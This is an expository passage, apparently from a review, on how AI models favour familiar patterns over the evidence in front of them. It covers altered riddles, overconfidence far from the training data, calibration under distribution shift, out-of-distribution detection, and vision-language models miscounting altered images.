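The models' errors on altered riddles came mostly (90.8%) from treating the riddle as a trick question. Memorisation seems to be part of the reason. Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The more accurately a model did this, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. The comparison with people is less even than it looks, because the experimenters discarded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, whereas the models had probably seen most of them in training. People also tend to take questions literally, which suits the altered riddles.

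Failing an altered puzzle could also mean that the model can't do the reasoning. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 famous puzzles trivial with small edits. In one, chameleons of two different colours turn into the third colour when they meet, and the solver must say whether all of them can end up the same colour. The original has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and proving that the answer is no takes some thought. The altered version has 15 purple and 15 yellow, which can pair off and all turn maroon. To test whether the models could do the reasoning, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the altered puzzles with the same logic in a new setting, such as football fans who change teams. Every model they tested did better on these than on the altered originals, with GPT-4o, for example, scoring 52% instead of 33%.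 The resemblance to a famous puzzle therefore caused some of the errors.

Their scores on the full set also show how much models improved between generations. The last four in the table are reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working at length before they answer.

| Model | Original puzzles right | Altered puzzles right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
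| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

The gap between the two columns shrinks from 62 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 13 for o3. But a correct answer can overstate how well a model understood a problem. For the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered "yes" by working through the original proof and finding that the contradiction no longer appeared. It didn't notice that the two equal groups could simply pair off.

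*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage for reasoning models on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 59.7% of them and GPT-4o solved 29.5%. o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved 3 that o3 missed. Some of the altered puzzles are debatable, which probably lowers every score. In one, a dog crosses a river with no bridge and keeps its fur dry. The stock answer is that the river is frozen, but the altered version is set on a hot, rainy day, so the solver apparently has to conclude that the dog has no fur.

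Writing out the working probably helps because it makes the likelihood more precise, so the prior has less influence, as McCoy and colleagues' argument suggests. It is harder to say how far the problem persists in the best current systems. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine of their models with reasoning switched off. Gemini 3.1 Pro still lost very little accuracy on the altered riddles, while each of the other eight treated more than a third of them as trick questions. None of these tests include models released since the middle of 2026. The tests also score accuracy rather than confidence, so they show that models give the familiar answer, but not how much probability the models assigned to it.

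*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to medicine, where more is at stake. It uses 5,383 pairs of written cases covering 49 diseases. The second case in each pair keeps most of the first patient's description but replaces the findings that distinguish the disease from the closest competing diagnosis, so that the competing diagnosis becomes correct. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96.1% of them. The main measure is how often a model that diagnosed the first case correctly gives the same diagnosis for the second. Among the 17 models and medical AI systems tested, the strongest were accurate on the first cases but often repeated the diagnosis on the second.

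In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning never mentioned the decisive symptom. In many of the others, it mentioned the symptom but analysed it too little or explained it away. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, but writing out its reasoning did not prevent these errors.

### When the common pattern is the right bet

Favouring the common pattern is usually sensible. If a photo is too blurred to show the animal but the ground is clearly grass, "cow" is the best answer. If the last word of the cowboy riddle were smudged, "Friday" would be the best guess. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggest that gradient starvation may help explain why large networks work well on new examples, because a network that concentrates on frequent features ignores the quirks of individual training photos. A model also has to assume something about how its training examples relate to the cases it will meet in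 use. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, which *Gradient Starvation* cites, learning is impossible without such assumptions.

Favouring the most common pattern works as long as the training frequencies still hold and the evidence in the present case is weak. In the altered riddles and the medical cases, the evidence is strong, because the text includes the word "Monday" or the decisive symptom. On the coast with equal numbers of cows and camels, the training frequencies no longer hold.

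The ground rule can also lose far more accuracy than it can gain. It beats the 97% shape rule only where more than 97% of the animals are on their usual ground. In training, where 99% are, it is more accurate by two percentage points, but on the coast it is less accurate by 47. A developer who has only the training photos, or test photos from the same source, will see the two-point gain but cannot measure the loss.

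## Why confidence stays high on unfamiliar inputs

The animal classifier stayed confident on the coast because the sand resembled something in its training photos. But a standard classifier also has no step that ensures its confidence falls when an input looks like nothing in its training photos.

### Distance from the boundary

Suppose the clothing shop's model uses only sleeve length. In its training photos, most T-shirts have sleeves of about 20 cm, most shirts have sleeves of about 60 cm, and no sleeve is longer than 70 cm. Some T-shirts have long sleeves, so training settles on a probability of 88% for "shirt" at 60 cm. With two possible answers, softmax depends only on the gap *z* between their logits:

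$$p(\text{shirt} \mid \text{input}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = 0.1 \times (\text{sleeve length in cm} - 40)$$

At 40 cm, the decision boundary, the gap is zero and each answer gets 50%. At 60 cm the gap is 2 and the higher-scoring answer gets 88%. That answer gets 98% at 80 cm, which is twice as far from the boundary as 60 cm, and 99.995% at 140 cm, which is five times as far. No shirt has sleeves 140 cm long, so the photo may show a curtain, but the model is more confident about it than about any garment in its training data.

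The formula contains the position of the boundary and how steeply the probability changes across it. The training examples determine both, but no term measures whether the current input resembles any of those examples. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that the same is true of deep networks. Their last layer computes confidence from the distance between an input's internal representation and the decision boundaries, regardless of how far the input is from the training data. Because the probabilities of the listed answers always add up to 100%, the 99.995% only expresses confidence in "shirt" over "T-shirt".

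### Confidence far from the training data

The sleeve rule is a single straight line, and a network can learn much more complicated functions. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of networks nevertheless behaves like the sleeve rule at great distances. These networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Because a ReLU is straight except for one kink, such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the logit for answer *k* is a linear function of the input *x*:

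$$f_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

The theorem requires that no two answers have the same slopes $v_k$ in any region, which is almost always true of a trained network. Then for almost every input *x* there is some answer *k* with

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} p(k \mid \alpha x) = 1$$

Here α multiplies every number in the input, like raising the brightness of every pixel in an image. As α grows, the input moves along a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so the line can't re-enter one it has left, and there are finitely many, so it must eventually stay in one. There, each logit changes at a constant rate. The gap between the fastest-rising logit and the others grows without limit, so its softmax probability approaches 100%. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the logits by a constant, only delays this rise in confidence to larger values of α.

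Real pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images. Hein and colleagues tested four image classifiers on random noise, multiplying each noise image until the network was 99.9% confident. The median multiple ranged from 1.5 to 28 across the classifiers. When they then forced the pixels back into the permitted range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. The theorem also doesn't cover transformers, the networks behind current language models, because they include operations that are not piecewise linear.

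High confidence far from the training data results from a network's design, and some designs avoid it. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of terms that shrink towards zero with distance from the training examples. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so every answer gets about the same probability. Hein and colleagues also proved this, but they considered building modern networks with the same guarantee an open problem.

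### Why confidence often falls anyway

The theorem implies that confidently misclassified inputs exist, but not that unfamiliar inputs usually get high confidence. One of Hein and colleagues' networks sorted photos into ten classes of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 95% on new photos from these classes, 80% on photos of house numbers and 83% on unscaled noise. Its confidence on the house numbers and noise was much too high, since they belong to none of the ten classes, but it was lower than on the animals and vehicles.

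Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, asked why confidence separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones as well as it does. Researchers measure this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across common image datasets and networks, plain softmax confidence scores between 0.75 and 0.99, and methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs typically add only 0.01 to 0.05.

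Their explanation is that a deep network acts as a filter, because training keeps the features that distinguish the classes and discards the rest. An unfamiliar picture seldom contains those features in the usual combinations, so it produces weaker activity in the last layer, which means smaller logits and lower confidence. An example with only one or two features, like the sleeve example, leaves out this filtering and makes the problem look worse than it is. When softmax confidence did fail in their experiments, it was more because the network gave the unfamiliar picture nearly the same internal representation as a familiar one than because it was extrapolating far from the data.

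### Adversarial examples

A model can also be confidently wrong on inputs very close to its training data. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (fully bright). Suppose the logit gap between "cat" and "dog" changes by 0.2 per unit change in any of these numbers. Changing every number by 0.01, each in the direction that favours "dog", moves the gap by 6.1. A picture that was 88% "cat" becomes 98% "dog", although a person would hardly see a difference. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the gap by about 0.1.

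Hein and colleagues changed each pixel in their four networks' test images by up to a tenth of the brightness range, or three tenths for handwritten digits. Every network's average confidence on the altered images was at least 99.9%. On the animals and vehicles, the AUROC was 0.03, so an altered picture almost always got higher confidence than an ordinary one. Rejecting low-confidence pictures would therefore have tended to remove ordinary pictures before altered ones.

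### Two kinds of uncertainty

Even when a model's confidence is low, you can't tell from the score alone which kind of uncertainty is responsible. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the world. For example, a handwritten mark halfway between a 1 and a 7 is ambiguous, and more training examples won't settle which it is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and suitable training data can reduce it. Pearce and colleagues give the example of a network trained only on digits that has to classify a picture of clothing.

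Comparing several networks can separate the two. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating groups of networks, describes two extreme cases. Suppose ten networks, trained separately on the same clothing photos, classify a new one. If all ten give "shirt" 50%, the photo is probably ambiguous. If five give "shirt" 99% and the other five give "T-shirt" 99%, the training data have not determined the answer. The average is 50% in both cases. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one answer has all the probability, splits the total into two parts:

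$$\underbrace{H(\text{average prediction})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\text{average of } H(\text{each prediction})}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{disagreement}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Both photos have a total uncertainty of 0.69. For the ambiguous photo, all of it is aleatoric. For the disputed one, 0.06 is aleatoric and 0.64 is epistemic, apart from rounding. Any one of the ten networks gives 50% confidence for the ambiguous photo and 99% for the disputed one, so the photo with more epistemic uncertainty gets the higher confidence. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) proves that this must happen for some networks in the group whenever two inputs have the same total uncertainty and the networks disagree more about one of them. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, says that the two kinds of uncertainty can't be separated directly from a classifier's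 probabilities. It recommends training the network to also output a spread for each logit, and estimating epistemic uncertainty with an additional method such as a group of networks.

### Calibration under distribution shift

How much this matters depends on the inputs a model receives in practice, which are rarely random noise. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty on distorted inputs. They tested image classifiers on photos with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities. With every method, accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased. For a standard network trained on the ten kinds of animals and vehicles, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12.7 percentage points on the median set of distorted photos and at least 28.8 on the worst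 quarter. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks (an ensemble) reduced these figures to 3.7 and 11.0.

Good calibration on familiar data did not generally carry over to unfamiliar data. Temperature scaling, tuned on undistorted photos, worked well on slightly distorted photos but much less well on strongly distorted ones. Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on sequences from those classes mixed with sequences from sixty others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

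Newer image models behave differently. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older designs with three newer ones on ImageNet, a collection of photos in a thousand categories. The newer models were underconfident on familiar photos. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of test photos, their calibration error fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, while the older models' error rose by 2 to 5.

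Part of this improvement arises because the newer models start out underconfident. Shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in every model, though less in the newer ones. If a shift lowers a model's accuracy from 86% to 76% and its confidence from 77% to 73%, the gap shrinks from 9 points to 3, even though confidence has fallen by less than accuracy. Recalibrating on familiar photos removes the initial underconfidence. When Hekler and colleagues did this, one of the newer models was worse calibrated under severe distortion than it was without recalibration. The newer designs also had no advantage on four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks, an older architecture, were consistently better calibrated.

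In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers and tested them under realistic shifts, such as a change of scanner or location, in eight tasks. Classifiers that started from foundation models, large networks already trained on broad collections of images, were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. Broad training probably helps partly because it leaves fewer inputs unfamiliar. But methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data.

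It is harder to say what counts as unfamiliar for a language model, since few people know what is in its training text. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) tested the effects of unfamiliar language and unfamiliar facts separately. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions in English and in Marathi, a language of western India, and then stated how likely their answers were to be right. Translating the questions changed the models' calibration little. Calibration was much worse on 201 questions that native speakers wrote about local events, which the Marathi press had reported before the models' training ended. The models still stated high confidence in their made-up answers after reviewing them.

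Post-training may also raise confidence on unfamiliar inputs. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction tuning made models more confident in languages with little training text, even when the tuning data did not include those languages, but did not improve accuracy.

Domain shift can make a model's confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, as well as less well calibrated. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested models that pick out names in financial text. The softmax confidence of one type of model separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92 on familiar text, but only 0.63 on news and 0.62 on tweets. A small generative model started lower, at 0.80, and fell only to 0.69 and 0.72. Confidence based on repeated answers, much as in Nakkiran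 and colleagues' method, was better calibrated except at the top of the scale, where the model could repeatedly give the same wrong answer on unfamiliar text.

In some models, the confidence score hardly varies. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions about pictures with an average confidence of 99.9% but got 55.6% right. The way the researchers combined token probabilities over short answers may partly explain the high scores. But users can't identify unfamiliar pictures from a score that is always near 100%.

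### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An obvious remedy is to give the model the missing term. Liu and colleagues worked out what an ideal model would do if it knew the probability *q* that an input came from the same domain as its training data. For *K* possible answers, the rule is

$$p(\text{answer} \mid x) = q \times p_{\text{model}}(\text{answer} \mid x) + (1-q) \times \frac{1}{K}$$

If *q* is 2% for the 140 cm sleeve, the probability of "shirt" drops from 99.995% to 51%. The rule gives the best result in the worst case, so it can be too cautious. For example, a model trained on trucks but not pickups should still guess "truck" for a pickup.

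To approximate *q*, Liu and colleagues replaced the last layer of a standard network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. They also limited how much each earlier layer can stretch or squeeze distances, because networks tend to give very different inputs nearly the same internal representation, and the last layer then can't distinguish them. This network was better calibrated and better at detecting unfamiliar inputs than other methods that use a single network. It can't preserve distances exactly, because a network has to discard information to classify anything.

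Other methods leave the classifier as it is and add an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs that don't seem to come from the training distribution. Some detectors flag inputs on which the classifier has low confidence, and others flag inputs whose internal representations are far from those of the training examples. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither can work reliably. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns the features that distinguish cats from dogs. If an aeroplane shares some of those features, the classifier can confidently label it a cat or a dog, and it had no reason to learn the features that distinguish aeroplanes from both.

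In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was tested on dogs. A distance-based detector separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing, because the network represented dogs much like cats. Confidence-based detectors also did poorly, even on larger networks. When set to accept 95% of familiar photos, they accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 models. They also tend to flag familiar photos as unfamiliar when the photos show several objects, where doubt about the label is aleatoric.

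Li and colleagues also found limits to the usual improvements. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as a model sees more familiar data, so it becomes less useful for detecting foreign inputs, even though they remain just as common. Adding an "anything else" category works if the foreign examples in training resemble those the model meets later. A network trained to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", correctly rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Larger models trained on more data do better, but even the largest one they tested had representations of some foreign images that no detector could separate from those of familiar ones.

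This is a strong argument against expecting a general-purpose detector, but a weaker one against using a detector at all, since Pearce and colleagues report AUROCs of up to 0.99 for easier cases. Detecting unfamiliar inputs also conflicts with handling them well. A good animal classifier should recognise a cow on a beach rather than reject the photo because the background is unusual. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain about a wide range of foreign images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than ten percentage points.

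Researchers can apply the same tools to text, because a language model chooses each token much as a classifier chooses a label. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) measured the distance from a model's internal representation to the boundaries between its chosen token and the alternatives. Made-up answers tended to lie closer to the boundaries than correct ones.

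## When a model answers from prior knowledge against the picture

The models often answered the altered riddles as if the text still said "Friday", even though it said "Monday". Vision-language models can make the same kind of mistake with a picture. Researchers call a picture like the one of the five-legged dog a counterfactual image, and they call "four", the right answer for an ordinary dog, the canonical answer. The altered photo can show whether a model counted the legs or only recognised a dog, because the two lead to different answers, whereas with an ordinary photo both lead to "four".

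### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, introduced VLMBias, a benchmark of 1,392 pictures. They tested five models from early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On 66 unaltered pictures, all five identified every subject and answered every question correctly. Across the seven tasks with altered pictures, they averaged 17.05%. Six of the tasks involved counting:

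| Altered picture | Right answers | Expected but wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Car and shoe logos with changed elements | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess and xiangqi positions with one piece removed or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 93.5% |
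| Patterned grids with one odd cell | 22.4% | 43.5% |

The seventh task used yes/no questions about optical illusions, on which guessing would score 50%. Without this task, the average is only 11.4%. In one classic illusion, two equal circles look different in size because of the circles around them. The models answered 78% of questions about classic illusions correctly, but only 24% after Vo and colleagues changed the pictures, for example by making the two circles different sizes. Most of the models seem to have recognised the illusion and given the textbook answer.

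The grids test a different kind of expectation. Each cell contains some circles or tally marks, and the number rises steadily from the edge of the grid to the centre. One cell breaks the pattern, for example by having two circles where there should be three. When models miscounted the odd cell, 56% of their wrong answers were the number that fitted the pattern. Vo and colleagues invented these grids, so the models can't have memorised them, and the expectation must have come from the rest of the picture.

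The models were also very sure of their answers. Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five times on every question and asked how confident they were. The two models got about 18% of the answers right but stated an average confidence of 91%. On average, 93% of the repeated answers agreed, so repeating the question produced almost none of the disagreement that was a warning to the user when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays.

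### Newer models

VLMBias is hard partly for reasons unrelated to prior knowledge. Some questions require counting around 30 chess pieces, and a car's logo may fill only a small part of the photo. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) kept most of the counts small and made the changes easy to see, such as a rabbit with four ears or a giraffe with five heads. They used an image generator to make an ordinary picture of each subject and then change only the number of parts, and they checked all 554 pairs in the benchmark by hand.

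Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, although they saw each picture for only a few seconds. The human scores are majority votes of 25 people per picture, so one person would probably do slightly worse. On the altered pictures, 77% of the models' errors were the canonical answer. Models that were simply bad at counting should have made more varied mistakes.

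Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on altered ones. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, got 64.6% on the altered pictures. A high score on ordinary pictures is therefore weak evidence that a model is counting.

Models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones, giving the canonical answer for about two thirds of the pictures with parts removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added. This may be partly sensible. In ordinary photos, one of a horse's legs is often hidden behind another, so seeing only three legs is much weaker evidence of a missing leg than seeing two heads is of an extra head.

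The rise from 17% on VLMBias to 49.5% on CounterCount doesn't measure progress, because the tests differ so much. On VLMBias, GPT-5 scored 30.7%. It got 85% of the chess questions right, but under 5% of those about animals' legs.

The evidence on flagship models is more informal. Anthropic described Claude Fable 5 as the state of the art for vision when announcing it. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported that Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many of the image problems its author tried, while Google's Gemini models could not. Those problems did not test counterfactual images. In a discussion at the newsletter AGI Friday, someone showed OpenAI's Sol a picture of a hand with six digits. Sol miscounted three times, and each time got it right when told to count systematically. Claude Opus 5 counted six and pointed out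 the extra finger. Trying a few pictures can show that the problem still occurs, but not how often.

### Reasoning, warnings and tools

Reasoning models did much better than others on the altered text puzzles. CounterCount's main test ran with reasoning switched off, but when Alzahrani and colleagues switched it on for four open models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 3.8 points on average. They did not try this with the two closed models. When they warned all sixteen models that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw, average accuracy rose from 49.5% to 53.8%.

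Vo and colleagues found similarly small gains from instructions. Telling models to ignore prior knowledge added 1.9 points, and asking them to check their answer added 2.7. Among the reasoning models they tested, accuracy rose with the length of reasoning to a peak of about 40%, then fell. Models may reason longest about the pictures that are hardest for them, so the fall doesn't prove that too much reasoning does harm. o3 answered 36% of the questions without any reasoning, which suggests that it often had no sign that the question was difficult.

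Another approach is to show the model the relevant part of the picture more clearly. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing What Is Actually There* with PriVE-Bench, a set of altered pictures that includes objects with missing parts, changed logos and edited brain scans. In the scans, they replaced the tumour region with the same region from another type of MRI image, so that it no longer matched the surrounding tissue. Their prompts drew attention to the usual fact before the question, which probably made the test harder. GPT-5 got 78.3% right on the original pictures and 46.7% on the altered ones.

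Sun and colleagues then added a crop or an enlarged view centred on the altered region, so the models didn't have to search for it. The better of the two views raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8. For the six open models, the better view changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +0.5 points. On the counting questions, enlarging the region lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points.

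Some small models count legs much more accurately because developers trained them to point. Moondream-2B lists the coordinates of each item, and the length of the list is the count. It got 74% of the animal questions in VLMBias right, compared with 2% for the five large models. Molmo-72B, which can answer with or without pointing, got 90% right when it pointed. A model that has to locate every leg can't easily stop at the usual number. But Moondream-2B got none of the grid questions right, so pointing doesn't help with every kind of question.

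### Is the evidence missing or unused?

A model could say that a five-legged dog in a picture has four legs because it failed to encode the fifth leg, leaving its internal representation the same as for an ordinary dog. Alternatively, the model could encode the fifth leg, which would change the representation, but fail to use that evidence when it answers.

The answer alone doesn't show whether the model failed to encode the extra leg or encoded it but was swayed more by prior knowledge. Suppose a model treats four-legged dogs as 10,000 times as probable as five-legged ones. If it hasn't encoded the extra leg, it will be 99.99% confident in "four". If it has encoded the leg as evidence that favours "five" by 100 to 1, "four" is still 100 times as probable, and the model will be 99% confident in the wrong answer.

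Researchers therefore look inside the model with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers. Vo and colleagues trained one on the output of the image encoder in a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, and it correctly told four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time. A probe on the last layer of the language model was right 89% of the time. Yet the complete model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. The probes could have picked up traces of the image editing rather than the number of legs, but they did at least as well on plain drawings of four or five rectangles.

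*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) reports a more detailed study of ten open models, mainly using pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. A language model has a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The logit lens takes the last token's hidden state after each layer and computes the logits as if the network ended there. The researchers used it to compare the logits for "blue" and "yellow" through the network. On average, the logit for the colour in the picture became the higher of the two between 36% and 71% of the way through, depending on the model. It was still higher at the end for 58% to 96% of the pictures.

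Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then compared the pictures where a model answered from the image with those where it answered from prior knowledge. If the failures came from poor encoding, the hidden states for a blue and a yellow banana should be more alike when the model fails. For most models, they were about equally far apart in both groups. Probes recovered the colour early in the network, and equally well whether or not the model reported it. This is good evidence that these models encode the colour even when they answer wrongly. The researchers also report that the final gap between the two logits predicts success, which is expected, because the higher logit determines the answer.

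To test what causes the answer, they used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another:

1. Run the model on the blue banana, to which it usually answers "blue".
2. Run it on an ordinary yellow banana and save the hidden states at a layer near the point where the two colours compete.
3. Run it on the blue banana again, but replace the hidden states at that layer with the saved ones.

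In nine models, this switched between 60% and 84% of all answers from the colour in the picture to the usual colour. Replacing only the last token's state switched at most 1% of them, and replacing only the image tokens produced most of the full effect. The answer therefore depends on information spread across the image tokens.

Patching doesn't show why a model sometimes ignores that information. The saved states came from a picture of a yellow banana, so a model that relied entirely on its image tokens would answer "yellow". Nooralahzadeh and colleagues point out that no answer changed from "yellow" to "blue", but they never inserted states that would favour "blue". Their attempt to correct failures was a more relevant test. They pushed hidden states in the direction that distinguishes altered pictures from ordinary ones, which raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 points in three models.

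CounterCount's results suggest where the information might get lost. Attention is the operation by which a token takes in information from other tokens, weighting each one. Alzahrani and colleagues measured how much attention the last token, which produces the answer, gave to the altered parts of the picture. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this attention was 35% higher when the model answered correctly than when it answered wrongly, and in Gemma 3 4B it was 20% higher. This is compatible with the probing results, because the image tokens can contain information that the last token doesn't take in.

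Too little attention to the picture is probably not the whole problem, because increasing it fixed few of the errors. Alzahrani and colleagues increased attention in 14 open models, using hand-drawn boxes to mark the right regions and choosing the best of 12 settings for each model. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points, a small part of the 42-point gap between ordinary and altered pictures. The models evidently had some evidence they didn't use, but the experiment can't establish that this was true of all the evidence.

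Counting may also involve more encoding failures than naming a colour. A model can tell that a banana is blue from any patch of its peel, but to count, it has to separate the parts and keep a tally. In CounterCount, accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. The leg-counting probe is the most direct evidence that a model can encode a number it fails to report, but it covers only one small model and only the distinction between four and five legs.

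### When the picture wins

Models sometimes make the opposite error and answer from the picture when the question calls for prior knowledge. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on pictures of objects in the wrong colours, such as a blue strawberry. The models were right at least 86% of the time when asked what colour the strawberry in the picture was. When asked what colour a strawberry usually is, they often answered "blue", and their accuracy fell from over 90% with an ordinary picture to between 18% and 56% with the altered one.

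Lietzow and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that bring in stored knowledge. Each layer runs attention several times in parallel, in units called heads. In their patching tests, 2.5% to 4.8% of heads stood out, and the researchers switched off a small group of these. For pictures where a model had answered both questions correctly, this changed 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour, but at most 7.5% of the answers about the colour shown. They conclude that these models report what is in the picture by default and need an extra step to answer from knowledge.

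This seems to contradict VLMBias, where models gave the canonical number of legs 94% of the time. The type of question may explain much of the difference. If a colour is easy to read from the image tokens and a count is not, the picture would provide strong evidence about the colour but weak evidence about the count. Lietzow and colleagues also selected pictures on which the models could answer both questions, so their experiment doesn't explain the failures in VLMBias. They acknowledge that some of the asymmetry may come from how models handle the two wordings. Their result does rule out the simple account that language models always override images.

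### Words or recognition

Prior knowledge could come into play because of the words in the question or because the model recognises the object. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, studied the effect of words by asking small open models to fill a gap in a sentence. In their example, the sentence says that some women are playing something on the beach. From the text alone, a model may guess "volleyball", but the picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. Fang and colleagues measured the strength of the prior by comparing the text-only probabilities of the wrong guess and the right word:

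$$\text{prior strength} = \frac{p(\text{volleyball} \mid \text{text})}{p(\text{volleyball} \mid \text{text}) + p(\text{soccer} \mid \text{text})}$$

If the model gives volleyball a 60% probability and soccer 20% before it sees the picture, the strength of its prior is 0.75. In all five models tested, a stronger prior went with fewer correct answers once the model also had the picture.

They then asked simpler questions about the pictures. When Gemma 3 4B had kept its wrong guess, it still recognised the right activity 93% of the time and correctly answered questions about who was doing what 88% of the time. But it rejected false statements, such as that the women were playing volleyball, only 16% of the time, compared with 60% when it had corrected its guess. So the model had often recognised the soccer without ruling out volleyball. A general tendency to say "yes" may partly explain this,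 and that tendency led Alzahrani and colleagues to leave yes/no questions out of CounterCount.

Alzahrani and colleagues argue that these errors depend on the model recognising the subject in the picture. When they replaced the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", accuracy hardly changed. When they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which made the subject harder to recognise, accuracy rose by 4.3 points. In VLMBias, removing or changing the background raised average accuracy much more, from 17% to 38%.

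The first result shows that a model can answer from prior knowledge without being given the subject's name when the picture makes the subject obvious. It doesn't show that this knowledge must come from the visual side of the model, as they infer, because recognising a parrot in the picture could call up facts that the language model learned from text. Words can still add to the effect. When Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name above each picture, such as "Adidas" above a shoe with four stripes, average accuracy fell by 4.5 points.

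The studies differ partly because their questions provide different cues. The sentence about the beach suggests an answer by itself, so the model can respond from the text alone, as it can with questions about pictures that were never supplied. "How many legs does this animal have?" suggests much less until the model recognises a bird or a dog. In the grids, the surrounding cells were enough to suggest the wrong number, without a name or a familiar object.

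## Answers about pictures that were never supplied

An altered picture still gives a vision-language model evidence it could use. If the picture is missing, the model has only the question, and it should say that there is no picture. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that leading models often describe the missing picture instead. The researchers call this a mirage if the model expresses no doubt and doesn't mention that it is making an assumption.

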